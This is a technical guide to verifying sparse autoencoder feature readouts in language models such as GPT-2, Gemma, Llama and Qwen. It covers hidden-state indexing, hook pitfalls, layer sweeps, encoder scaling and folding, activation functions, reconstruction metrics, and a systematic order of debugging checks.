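After the last block, most language models normalise the residual vector once more before predicting the next token. In *Last layer hidden state*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a GPT-2 user asks whether the last of the 13 entries comes before or after this step. In the standard Hugging Face code for GPT-2 and Llama, it comes after. Entry 12 of GPT-2 small is therefore the normalised output of block 11, while the earlier entries are unnormalised.

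Researchers should check whether the last entry of `hidden_states` is normalised in their own model and library version. In another forum post, *Swin transformer hidden states( feature map) different*, a user of a vision model finds that the last entry does not equal the model's separate `last_hidden_state` output. The documentation page *model output tracing* describes collecting `hidden_states` by recording the first output of each block. As described, this would leave the last entry unnormalised unless the library replaces it afterwards.

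One run is enough to tell whether the last entry of the list includes the model's final normalisation. The researcher records the last block's output directly, applies the normalisation to a copy, and checks which version matches the entry.

GPT-2's normalisation replaces a vector x with

y = g ⊙ (x − x̄) / s + b

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, g and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Before the model applies g and b, every normalised vector has a length of about √768, or 27.7. Suppose that two tokens have mean-centred vectors of length 150 and 300. Normalisation divides the first by 5.4 and the second by 10.8, so no single scaling factor can correct the feature activations. The learned vector g also changes the direction, by stretching some entries more than others.

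This problem affects SAEs trained on the output of the last block, such as Gemma Scope's layer-25 SAE for the 26-block Gemma 2 2B. The layer-11 SAE for GPT-2 small is unaffected because it was trained on the input to the last block. Recording the last block's output directly avoids the problem for any model.

### Recording vectors with hooks

A hook is a function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. A forward hook receives that part's output, and a pre-hook receives its input. Using hooks removes the need to know what the list contains, but it can introduce other errors.

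One error is attaching the hook to the wrong part of the block. In OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, each encoder block has a layer called `final_layer_norm`, which normalises the vector before the MLP. A hook on this layer does not return the block's output, even though the name suggests that the layer comes at the end of the block.

The output format can also vary between blocks. Some return a tuple with the residual vectors first, so a hook has to take `output[0]`. Others return the vectors directly, and `output[0]` then selects the first passage in the batch and discards the rest. If the batch has only one passage, no data is lost and later code may run normally, so the error may not appear until the researcher processes several passages together. The hook should check which format it received and confirm that the result has separate dimensions for passages, tokens and vector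 entries.

A hook may also save a reference to a vector instead of a copy. If the model later adds a block's output to the same memory, the saved vector changes too. In the worst case, the saved vector for every layer ends up being the last layer's. Copying the vector inside the hook prevents this.

Code that deliberately changes activations can interfere in a similar way. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi test whether a feature causes failures by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream. A capture hook that runs at the same site after the subtraction records the changed vector, so the feature will appear weak or absent. A hook left over from an earlier experiment has the same effect, so running the comparison on a freshly loaded model is safer.

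Marín reports that recent versions of the Transformers library (4.40 and later) install internal hooks on every layer when the user requests hidden states. Marín's code added its own pre-hooks to the same layers, and the two sets of hooks called each other repeatedly. Sometimes Python stopped the loop with an error, but sometimes the model silently returned NaN ("not a number"), which represents an undefined result. Marín fixed this by turning off the model's general setting for returning hidden states and requesting them separately for each run. The code also installs one hook at a time and removes it even if the run fails.

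Some implementations of a JumpReLU encoder turn NaN into zero, because testing whether NaN exceeds a threshold always returns false. The feature then appears inactive, which hides the NaN. The script should therefore check that all captured values are finite before it applies the SAE.

### Copying vectors to test a hook

Marín also describes a possible mismatch between the list of captured activations and the hooked layers. The experiment used pairs of runs on the same question, one ending in a correct answer token and the other in an incorrect one. For each layer, Marín copied the input vector from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how far this restored the correct answer's score. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about complete at every layer, and it averaged 138% on one group of questions. Marín attributes this to copying vectors from the wrong layer and excludes the model.

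If the two runs differ only in the last token, and the copy replaces that token's whole vector, everything the model computes from that point on should match the correct run, so recovery should be 100% at every layer, including the first. Complete recovery at every layer therefore does not prove that the layers were misaligned. An average of 138% suggests a fault, but so does the average of about zero in LLaMA-2 13B, which Marín treats as a valid result.

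The same reasoning can be used to test layer indexing without published values. The researcher runs two passages that differ only in their last token, copies that token's vector from one run into the other at the supposedly matching layer, and compares the two runs' final outputs at that token. If the indices match, the outputs should be equal apart from rounding. Marín's corrected code uses the same type of hook to capture the vector and to insert it, so both operations use the same site. But this test cannot show whether the site the code calls layer 8 is the one the SAE's publisher used.

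### The layer sweep

A layer sweep answers that question by applying one published SAE to the vectors at every captured index. The researcher compares each set of local activations with the published ones and plots the agreement against the index:

```
for i in layer_indices:
    vectors = capture(model, ids, layer=i)
    local = encode(sae, vectors)[:, feature]
    score[i] = agreement(published, local)
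```

The loop should call the research code's own capture function, so that any error in how that function handles layer numbers shows up. It should also drop the start token's value, as in the ordinary comparison. For GPT-2 small, the sweep takes at most 13 short runs per passage.

Correlation is a good measure to plot, along with the regression slope. *Gemma Scope* rescaled activations before training its SAEs because activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A wrong layer may therefore give a high correlation but a slope far from 1. If no published activations are available, the SAE's reconstruction error is a weaker substitute.

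The height of the peak matters as well as its position. Chen's local values for GPT-2 matched the published ones once the text had a start token, so at the right index, correct code should produce values close to the published ones. If a sweep peaks at the expected index with a correlation of only 0.7, the layer may be right, but something else is probably wrong.

A peak one index away from the expected one suggests an offset, and repeating the sweep with an SAE from another layer can confirm it. The table shows the patterns that several faults would produce with the GPT-2 SAEs for layers 6 and 8, which read entries 6 and 8. These patterns follow from how the lists are built.

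| Peak for layer-6 SAE | Peak for layer-8 SAE | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | Indexing is correct |
| 5 | 7 | List leaves out the embedding |
| 7 | 9 | List has an extra item at the beginning |
| 12 | 16 | List has two vectors per block, one after attention and one after the MLP |
| 6 | 4 | List runs backwards |
| Flat and lower | Flat and high | Function always returns entry 8 |
| No clear peak | No clear peak | Wrong tokens or a fault in the readout |

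Checking against only one SAE can miss the backwards list. GPT-2's list has 13 entries, numbered 0 to 12, so entry 6 is in the middle and keeps its index when the order is reversed. The layer-6 SAE would pass even though almost all the other layers were wrong.

The second SAE can also reveal a problem with the last entry in the list. If that entry has been normalised, a last-layer SAE may fit the previous entry best, which looks like an offset of one. An SAE from the middle of the model would still fit best at the expected index.

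Testing with two SAEs from the same release does not show whether a mismatch comes from an error in the code or a misunderstanding of the publisher's convention. A researcher who wrongly believes that the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on block outputs will expect entries 7 and 9, so correct code will appear to be off by one for both. The hook name in the release, `hook_resid_pre`, shows that the SAEs were trained on block inputs.

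On short passages, a wrong index may score well by chance. It is safer to average over several features and check how many peak at the same index.

### Why neighbouring layers can pass

The peak may be broad because each block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. *Gemma Scope* notes that the output of a single attention or MLP layer is typically a small fraction of the residual vector.

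*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) used this similarity to reduce the compute needed to train SAEs for three Pythia models. It measured the angles between different layers' residual vectors, grouped layers with similar directions, and trained one SAE for each group. It chose the groups so that their largest angular distances averaged less than 0.2. On the usual scale, where opposite directions have a distance of 1, this is 36 degrees.

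| Model | Layers grouped | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 |

The shared SAEs left only about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained than separate SAEs for each layer. But each shared SAE was trained on every layer in its group, whereas a layer sweep applies an SAE to layers it was not trained on. Ghilardi and colleagues cite earlier experiments that tested this more directly by applying an SAE to other layers. Reconstruction got worse as the layers got further apart, and the loss of quality correlated with the angle between them.

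Ghilardi and colleagues also found that individual features of the shared SAEs typically activated most strongly in one layer but remained active in the adjacent ones. In a layer sweep, a feature's activation should therefore often rise and fall gradually around the correct index.

Ghilardi and colleagues left the last layer out of the groups because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern. Mendoza-Smith also left out the last layer of Pythia-70M, where even the standard SAE failed to preserve the model's predictions. A sharp drop at the end of a sweep may therefore be normal, even if the last entry is unnormalised.

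### Choosing features that separate neighbours

Whether a neighbouring layer passes depends on the feature. Let w be the feature's encoder row, b its bias and x_L the residual vector at entry L. Before the encoder applies its threshold, the feature's value is

z_L = w · x_L + b

Block L adds its output B_L to the vector, so the value at the next entry differs by

z_(L+1) − z_L = w · B_L

The change depends only on how much the block adds in the feature's direction, w. Suppose a residual vector in GPT-2 small has length 100, and the next block adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it, turning the total by only 11 degrees. If w has length 1 and is unrelated to the added vector, the feature's value typically changes by about 20/√768, or 0.7. An activation of 12 would become 11.3 or 12.7, which is easy to miss in a plot of correlations. But if the block's output points directly along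 w, the same activation becomes 32.

If the next block strengthens the feature in the same proportion at every token, you can detect the wrong layer only from the slope. An uneven change also lowers the correlation. For example, a passage might have published activations of (0, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0). If the next block removes the feature from the third token and strengthens it on the fifth, giving (0, 0, 0, 12, 9, 0), the correlation falls to 0.81.

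The best test features are therefore those whose activations a nearby block changes at some tokens but not others. Telling entry 8 from entry 7 requires features that block 7 changes, and telling it from entry 9 requires features that block 8 changes. A single feature may distinguish entry 8 from only one of these neighbors.

Features that depend on context are good candidates for this check, because attention has to bring in information from earlier tokens before they can fire. Features that respond to one word are probably less useful, since the word's identity is present from the embedding onwards. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 feature 17,491, labelled as a cryptographic keys feature, was almost inactive except in sentences containing "the keys". Entries 7 and 9 probably contain much of the same information about that word as entry 8, so this feature may not distinguish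 them from it.

These are only rules of thumb, but researchers can test candidate features directly. They can run the stored passages, compute each feature at every captured index, and keep the features whose values correlate least between neighbouring indices. They should select features without using the published values, because otherwise they might keep only those that happen to peak where expected.

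## Turning a captured vector into a feature value

Once the code has the right vector, it has to convert that vector into a feature activation. This step, the readout, takes a few lines of arithmetic, but releases differ in which operations they leave to the user.

### The encoder's operations in order

An encoder can apply up to five operations to a captured vector x:

1. Divide x by a constant C, so that vectors from different layers have a similar average length.
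2. Subtract the decoder bias b_dec, the constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction.
3. Multiply the result by the encoder matrix W_enc.
4. Add the encoder bias b_enc.
5. Apply the activation function σ.

As a single formula, this is

f(x) = σ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

Every SAE here has an encoder matrix, an encoder bias and an activation function. A feature's pre-activation is its value just before the activation function. Some releases also require the user to scale the captured vector or subtract the decoder bias.

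### Folding the scaling into the weights

*Gemma Scope* used all five operations during training, with C chosen so that the scaled vectors had an average squared length of 1. Before releasing the SAEs, the team built C and the decoder bias into the other parameters, a step known as folding:

b′_enc = C(b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = Cθ

Here θ holds the JumpReLU thresholds. The encoder matrix stays the same, and the user only has to compute

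f(x) = JumpReLU_θ′(W_enc x + b′_enc)

Every term in this sum is C times as large as in training, so the activations are too. A script that uses the training formula with the original parameters gets the right pattern of activations, but each one is 1/C times the value from the released weights.

A constructed example feature has encoder row (0.6, 0.8), encoder bias −0.7, threshold 0.4 and decoder bias (0.5, 0.5), with C equal to 10. Folding changes the encoder bias to −14, the threshold to 4 and the decoder bias to (5, 5). The table shows what happens to the captured vector (30, 20).

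| Calculation | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Folded weights, raw vector (correct) | 20 | 20 |
| Folded weights, minus the decoder bias | 13 | 13 |
| Folded weights, vector divided by 10 | −10.6 | 0 |
| Training weights, scaling and decoder bias included | 2 | 2 |
| Training weights, scaling left out | 32.6 | 32.6 |

Scaling mistakes often show in the number of active features. Dividing the vector again makes it too small to overcome the folded biases and thresholds, so most features stay inactive. If the weights need scaled input and the code skips the scaling, too many features activate.

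Subtracting the decoder bias a second time is harder to notice. It shifts each feature's pre-activation by a constant, which is −7 in this example. If the correct values at three tokens are 20, 10 and 6, the faulty ones are 13, 3 and −1 before the threshold and 13, 0 and 0 after it. The peak is still at the right token, but the two weaker activations are lost.

### What the main releases require

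He, Shu and colleagues (2024) scaled the training vectors for *Llama Scope* to an average length of 64, the square root of the number of entries in each vector (4,096). They then reversed the scaling in the weights, so the finished SAE takes raw vectors. Their encoder formula does not subtract the decoder bias. The downloaded files are still worth checking for a scaling factor or an average activation norm, since either could mean that a particular file needs scaled input.

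*SAE Res Qwen3.5 27B W80K L0 50*, the model card for one group of Qwen-Scope SAEs, includes usage code that multiplies the raw vector by the encoder matrix and adds the encoder bias to get 81,920 pre-activations, then keeps the 50 largest. The code doesn't replace negative values with zero, although *Qwen-Scope* describes the activation function as "Top-k ReLU". This changes the result only if fewer than 50 pre-activations are positive, in which case the code returns some negative activations.

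Captured vectors need more preparation for the GPT-2 releases. Joseph Bloom's SAEs subtract the decoder bias and, as the start-token results suggest, probably take mean-centred vectors as input. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan subtract each vector's own mean, normalise the vector and then subtract the decoder bias. No single slope can correct for leaving out this normalisation, as with a model's final normalisation.

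| SAEs | Scaling by the user | Subtract decoder bias | Activation function for the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | None | No | JumpReLU, one threshold per feature |
| Llama Scope | None, according to the paper | No | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | None in the usage code | No | Top 50 or top 100 |
| Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs | Probably centring | Yes | ReLU |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Centring and normalising each vector | Yes | Top-k, with k = 32 in the two SAEs tested |

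### Choosing the activation function

ReLU only sets negative pre-activations to zero, so a feature can have a small positive activation even when the thing it represents is absent. A lower encoder bias would remove these false positives but would also shrink the genuine activations. JumpReLU removes the false positives with a separate threshold and leaves values above that threshold unchanged.

BatchTopK is a variant of top-k that keeps k values per token on average. It ranks the values from all tokens in a batch together, so one token may have more active features than another.

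Suppose four features have pre-activations (5, 2, 0.6, −1) at one token. For BatchTopK, suppose the batch has a second token with pre-activations (6, 4, 3, 2.5).

| Activation function | Rule in this example | Activations at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replace negative values with zero | (5, 2, 0.6, 0) |
| Top-k | Keep the two largest values at this token | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK | Keep the four largest values across both tokens | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
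| JumpReLU | Apply thresholds of 1, 3, 0.5 and 1 | (5, 0, 0.6, 0) |

If a script uses ReLU where the publisher used JumpReLU, each extra activation lies below its feature's threshold. The researcher can confirm this by reading the thresholds from the SAE file. The strongest feature has the same activation with either function, so comparing only strong activations would not reveal the wrong function.

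Top-k keeps only the k strongest features on each token, so a feature can drop to zero because others became stronger. With BatchTopK, a feature's value can also depend on the other passages in the batch. Delisle and Tan recalculated the BatchTopK cutoff for every batch in their experiments on image models, including test batches. A script that does this may return different values for a passage when it is run alone and when it is run with others, a difference that looks like a padding or packing error.

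The activation function used in training may also differ from the one used to compute the published values. Tillman and Mossing trained with top-k, then switched to JumpReLU with one threshold for all features, set so that an average of k features fire per token. He et al. made a similar switch for Llama Scope. Neuronpedia lists the layer-4 Llama Scope SAE's architecture as "jumprelu" but its activation function as "relu", the same contradiction as on the Gemma page described earlier.

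### Why a feature's scale is a convention

Feature j adds the vector f_j d_j to the reconstruction, where f_j is its activation and d_j is its column of the decoder matrix. For any positive number a,

(a f_j)(d_j / a) = f_j d_j

Multiplying a feature's encoder row, encoder bias and threshold by a positive number, and dividing its decoder column by the same number, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used this fact to test a method for matching features between SAEs for image models. The method had to match every feature in an SAE to its counterpart in a reordered and rescaled copy of that SAE.

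An activation of 12 therefore means little unless you know the scale. *Gemma Scope* kept every decoder column at length 1 during training, and He and colleagues rescaled theirs to length 1 after training. With this convention, the activation is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

If the publisher used this convention but the local weights have decoder columns of other lengths, each feature's slope will depend on its column's length. A length of 2, for example, gives a slope of 0.5. The wrong model version can also make slopes vary between features, so the researcher should check whether the decoder lengths explain the slopes.

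Top-k is an exception, because rescaling one feature can change its rank among the others. Llama Scope (He et al.) avoided this problem during training by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder column before ranking them.

### When a library changes the model's weights

Some libraries change a model's weights as they load it. The model's predictions stay the same, but its internal vectors may differ. *Gemma Scope* includes code for loading Gemma 2 2B in TransformerLens, with separate settings for centring what the blocks write to the residual stream and for folding in the normalisation weights.

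Centring works for GPT-2 because each block subtracts the mean from a residual vector before using it. If the vector is (5, 1, 3), the block uses (2, −2, 0). The library can change the weights so that the residual stream holds (2, −2, 0) from the start. The model's predictions stay the same, but code that records the stream gets a different vector. If the entries of the vector at each token average close to zero, the vectors are centred.

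Llama, Gemma and Qwen models normalise vectors without subtracting the mean, so centring would change their predictions. The Gemma loading code turns it off. The code also turns off centring of the final output weights, which would shift all the output scores equally. Gemma 2 then applies a function that limits large scores, so the shift would change its predictions.

Folding normalisation weights affects a different capture site. After normalising a vector to get y, the model multiplies it entry by entry by a learned vector g, then multiplies the result by a matrix W. Since

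W(g ⊙ y) = (W diag(g)) y

the library can build g into W. The residual stream does not change, but a hook on the normalised vector now records y instead of g ⊙ y. *Gemma Scope* trained its transcoders on vectors from a model with this change, so code that feeds those transcoders must load the model the same way. Gemma 2 also normalises the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, but the library can't fold those weights because the results go straight into the residual stream.

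A local model can predict the same next tokens as the publisher's model and still produce different feature activations. If this happens, the researcher should compare the settings used to load each model.

### Precision in the readout

*Gemma Scope* compared its SAEs in 32-bit and bfloat16 arithmetic and found a negligible difference in the average trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality. He and colleagues used bfloat16 for all their activations and computations. These results support using 16-bit arithmetic for many purposes, but they are averages, so individual activations could still have the larger errors described earlier.

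The script should convert the captured vector and the encoder weights to 32-bit before multiplying them, because rounding the finished sum to bfloat16 can change the activation more than rounding the captured vector typically does. Rounding every entry of a length-100 vector to bfloat16 produces an error vector of length at most about 0.4. For a GPT-2 feature whose encoder row has length 1 and points in a direction unrelated to that error, this typically changes the activation by less than 0.02. Rounding the finished sum can change it by up to 0.25 if the sum is near 100. Converting to 32-bit does not undo rounding errors from earlier in the model.

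### Swapped matrices and wrong feature numbers

For Qwen3.5-2B, *Qwen-Scope* stores the encoder as a matrix with 32,768 rows and 2,048 columns, and the decoder with those dimensions reversed. Other releases may store the encoder the other way round. Forgetting to transpose such a matrix usually raises an error because the dimensions don't match.

Reshaping the weight matrix instead of transposing it raises no error, because the dimensions are right, but it scrambles the weights. Using the transposed decoder in place of the encoder also raises no error. It may even return partly correct values, because many SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, begin training with the encoder equal to the transposed decoder. Training then changes the two separately, so the activations may correlate with the published ones without matching them.

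Inspecting the decoder will not reveal whether encoder rows are assigned to the wrong features. Li moved encoder rows between features and left the decoder unchanged, so each feature's decoder direction still matched the original perfectly. But removing an altered feature never had nearly the same effect on the image model as removing the original.

Reading the wrong feature also gives unrelated values. This can happen if the code counts features from one instead of zero, or uses the right number with the wrong SAE file. *Gemma Scope* includes more than 2,000 SAEs, including several for the same layer and width that differ in sparsity. A feature number identifies the intended feature only in the SAE it came from.

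The encoder computes all features at once, so the script can compare the published activations with every local feature. If a different feature matches closely across several passages, the feature number is probably wrong. One passage is not enough, because a 17-token crop with only three active tokens could match one of 16,000 unrelated features by chance. If no feature matches, the researcher should look for a wrong file, a scrambled matrix or an earlier fault in the pipeline.

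### Pooling over tokens

Many studies reduce a feature's activations to one number per passage, a step called pooling. Tillman and Mossing used either the value at the last token or the maximum over all tokens. Including the start token or padding can change the maximum completely, even if every activation on the text is correct.

Averaging captured vectors before encoding them can also change a feature's value. Suppose a ReLU feature has pre-activations of −5, 11 and −3 at three tokens. Its activations are 0, 11 and 0, with an average of about 3.7 and a maximum of 11. If the code averages the three captured vectors before applying the encoder, the pre-activation and activation are both 1.

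A classifier's accuracy is unlikely to reveal a missing activation function, because Tillman and Mossing found that maximum pre-activations worked as well for classification as maximum activations.

The published activations can also test the pooling code. For published values of (0, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0), the maximum is 12, the average is about 3.2 and the last value is 0. The pooling function should return whichever of these the researcher uses when given this list. The researcher can then run the whole pipeline on the passage and check the pooled value again.

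### Matching signs to causes

The table summarises the patterns that the arithmetic predicts for readout errors. It assumes that the text, model and layer are correct.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct peaks, same slope on every feature | Different scaling constant | Compare the slope with C and 1/C |
| Correct peaks, different slopes on different features | Decoder columns of different lengths | Compare the slopes with the lengths |
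| Extra small activations | Missing threshold | Check that they all lie below the feature's threshold |
| Same difference on every active token, with some weak activations missing or added | Decoder bias wrongly subtracted or left out | Multiply the feature's encoder row by the decoder bias and compare |
| Nearly all features silent, or far too many active | Input scaling does not suit the weights | Run the encoder with and without scaling |
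| Unrelated values | Wrong feature number, wrong file or scrambled matrix | Search all features for a match |
| Values depend on the other passages in the batch | BatchTopK cutoff | Use the publisher's fixed threshold, if there is one |

The bias pattern is easiest to see before the threshold is applied. If the correct pre-activations are 20, 10 and 6 and the local ones are 13, 3 and −1, the difference is 7 at every token. After the threshold, the difference is 7 only at the first token, because the other two local activations are zero. The published record contains only activations, so the researcher has to compare them with local pre-activations on the tokens where the published feature is active.

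### Reconstruction metrics as a second reference

Publishers also report how well their SAEs work on average. These figures give the researcher a rough second reference, which covers all features but doesn't check individual activations. Three are common:

- The average number of active features per token.
- The fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always predicting the mean vector.
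- The added loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

The definitions vary. He and colleagues calculate explained variance without subtracting the mean vector:

1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Calculating explained variance without subtracting the vectors' mean can make the same reconstruction look better. Suppose half of the vectors' average squared length comes from their mean. If the SAE's squared error is 30% of the total squared length, this calculation gives 70% explained. The usual definition subtracts the mean, which halves the denominator and gives 40%.

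A test on short passages may give a lower reconstruction error than the published one. *Gemma Scope* measured its metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens, and found that the error rises quickly over the first few tokens.

Delisle and Tan ran 24 Gemma Scope SAEs on 128-token passages from Wikipedia. Each SAE's average number of active features was between 3% below and 18% above the number in its file name. For six Llama Scope SAEs, the average was 29 to 35, although He and colleagues give 50. Delisle and Tan do not explain this difference, but shorter passages may be part of the reason, since He and colleagues found that the average rose from 50 to 55 on much longer ones. A moderate difference on new text is therefore weak evidence of a bug, but a tenfold difference would be hard to attribute to the text.

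For a top-k SAE, the number of active features is almost useless as a check, because the activation function keeps k features even if the input is wrong. Reconstruction error and added loss are more useful. For example, He and colleagues report an added loss of 0.162 for the layer-15 SAE with 128,000 features on the base model. A much larger value on similar text would suggest a problem with the vectors, the scaling or the decoder.

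None of these metrics can confirm a feature's index or scale. Reordering the features the same way in the encoder and decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged, as does scaling a feature up in the encoder and down by the same factor in the decoder. Those differences appear only in the per-token activations.

### When one direction hides the error

A low reconstruction error can also mislead because massive activations may concentrate most of the variance in one direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

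To see why, let w be the dominant direction's share of the total variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up. If U is the fraction of variance unexplained, then

U_total = w U_dominant + (1 − w) U_rest

SAEs usually reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. Ignoring that term gives

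U_rest / U_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

The table shows results for four of the nine models tested. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to the rounded shares in the second column.

| Model | Share w | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside the dominant direction | Measured ratio | 1/(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.888% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 | 893 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.850% | 0.443% | 14.1% | 31.7 | 31.7 |
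| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.738% | 0.833% | 25.5% | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.575% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

This is a serious problem for checking code. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a readout that reconstructed the dominant direction perfectly and predicted the mean for everything else would still explain 99.89% of the variance. Losing the rest of the information in the vectors would lower its score by only 0.07 percentage points.

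The remedy is to measure the error with the dominant direction removed. The researcher subtracts the mean from a large sample of captured vectors and finds the unit direction v along which they vary most. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 vectors for this. For each token, the script then removes the part along v from both the reconstruction error r and the centred vector c:

r_rest = r − (v · r)v

c_rest = c − (v · c)v

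Dividing the average squared length of r_rest by the average squared length of c_rest gives the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction. The SAE should still receive the full vector, unless its publisher trained it with that direction removed.

For a published SAE, the ratio between the two error measures depends on the SAE's preprocessing and on which tokens the researcher includes. The median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For one OpenAI SAE, Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of 1.03 on normalised vectors and 10.9 on the original ones.

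Excluding the first position greatly reduces the dominant direction's share in some models but not in others. In GPT-2 small, the share fell from 97% to 4%. The effect also depends on whether the input has a start token. In Llama 3.1 8B without one, the share fell only from 98% to 91%. The researcher should therefore recalculate the share after excluding any tokens.

Qwen-Scope shows how outliers can distort the score in either direction. On a layer-7 SAE for Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan measured an unexplained fraction of 102% on all tokens, which is worse than predicting the mean. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms lowered it to 24%. On a layer-18 SAE, the same exclusion raised the fraction from 23% to 33%, because the outliers had made the reconstruction look better than it was on ordinary tokens.

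## Tracing a failed comparison to its cause and testing the check itself

The quickest way to find which step caused a mismatch between local and published values is to test the steps separately, starting with those that don't depend on any others. A researcher can also use the same tests to break a working pipeline on purpose and see whether the comparison detects the error.

### An order for the checks

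Each check below relies only on steps that earlier checks have covered:

1. Compare the token IDs with those of the published passage, including any start token. A match rules out altered text, different tokenisation, and missing or extra special tokens.
2. Give the same IDs to a reference copy of the model and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. A match makes wrong weights, attention masks and position numbers very unlikely.
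3. Plot the norm and mean of the captured vectors by position. If the only outlier is where it belongs, the rows are probably in the right order. The means show whether the vectors are centred.
4. Give the research code's encoder and the publisher's encoder the same made-up vector. If every feature matches, the readout's arithmetic is right.
5. Run the layer sweep. A high peak at the expected index rules out a wrong layer.
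6. Compare the values token by token on several features and passages. This covers what remains, such as a wrong feature number.

The reference copy in the second check should be the publisher's exact model, loaded in a fresh process with no hooks and given one passage at a time. If the research code normally runs passages in batches, it should do so here too, because some mask errors appear only in batches. Probabilities are better than raw output scores for this comparison, since some libraries shift all the scores equally when they load a model, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

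Another useful check is to confirm that two different passages give different outputs. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, loaded three Falcon-H1 models that each returned the same outputs whatever the input. The outputs varied by position and had a plausible scale, so nothing looked wrong. The researchers suspect their software environment but did not find the cause.

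The expected values for the fourth check should come from the publisher's own code, because a researcher who calculates them by hand may repeat the misreading that caused the fault. The test vector should be about as long as a real one and have a non-zero mean. If the vector is already centred, omitting the centring step from the readout won't change the result, so the check will miss the error.

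The encoder check comes before the layer sweep because the sweep uses the encoder at every index. If the encoder is wrong, the sweep can peak at the wrong layer.

### Which check exposes which fault

The table applies this order to GPT-2 small and Bloom's layer-8 SAE, with one fault at a time. "Pass" means the check should look normal despite the fault, "fail" means it should expose the fault, and "unclear" means either result is possible.

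| Fault | Token IDs | Model outputs | Norms and means | Encoder | Layer sweep | Per-token comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined text tokenised again | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Missing start token | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fine-tuned weights instead of the originals | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Mask for left padding never reaches the model | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
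| Captured rows one position late | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Vectors not centred | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Unclear |
| Next layer captured | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Encoder bias left out | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Fail |
| Wrong feature number | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Error in a library that both pipelines use | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

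Most of the cells are predictions to test, because nobody seems to have measured those results. The row on centring assumes that this SAE expects centred vectors and that the library centres them when it loads the model. Two cells in the last column rest on Chen's measurements. The correlations stayed high when the code left out only the start token or only the centring, so either fault alone could pass a correlation test.

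The first "fail" in a row shows where to look. Someone who runs only the last check will find that several faults look alike, and needs an extra test to tell them apart:

- A wrong feature number and late rows both give a low correlation at every layer. Moving the local values one position earlier restores the agreement only if the rows were late.
- Late rows and retokenised text both displace the values. With late rows the displacement begins at the first token, whereas with retokenised text it begins at the first token that changed.
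- Capturing the next layer and loading fine-tuned weights can both give a high correlation with slopes that vary between features. In a layer sweep, one index restores full agreement if the layer was wrong, but no index does if the weights were.
- A missing encoder bias and a wrongly subtracted decoder bias both shift a feature's pre-activations by a constant. If the constants for several features match the size of their entries in the encoder bias, that bias is missing.
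- A missing mask and a cropped passage both affect tokens that depend on earlier text. Running the passage alone removes the first problem but not the second.

### When two faults occur together

The usual way to debug is to change one thing, see whether the result improves, and undo the change if it doesn't. This can fail when two faults partly cancel each other out.

Suppose the published activations for six tokens are (0, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0) and the feature's encoder bias is −8. At the correct layer, the encoder's weighted sums are (5, 6, 12, 20, 11, 7). Adding the bias and setting negative values to zero gives the published activations. The local code has two faults: it omits the bias and captures the vectors one layer too late. The extra block's output happens to point partly against the feature's direction, which lowers the sums to (−1, 1, 6, 13, 3, 1).

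| State of the code | Local values | Correlation | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | (0, 1, 6, 13, 3, 1) | 0.99 | 2 |
| Only the layer repaired | (5, 6, 12, 20, 11, 7) | 0.98 | 8 |
| Only the bias repaired | (0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0) | 0.93 | 7 |
| Both repaired | (0, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |

Both repairs are correct, but making either one alone worsens both measures, so a researcher who judged them separately would reject both repairs. Because the original code gives a correlation of 0.99, the researcher might also decide that it was nearly right and blame the remaining difference on rounding or missing context.

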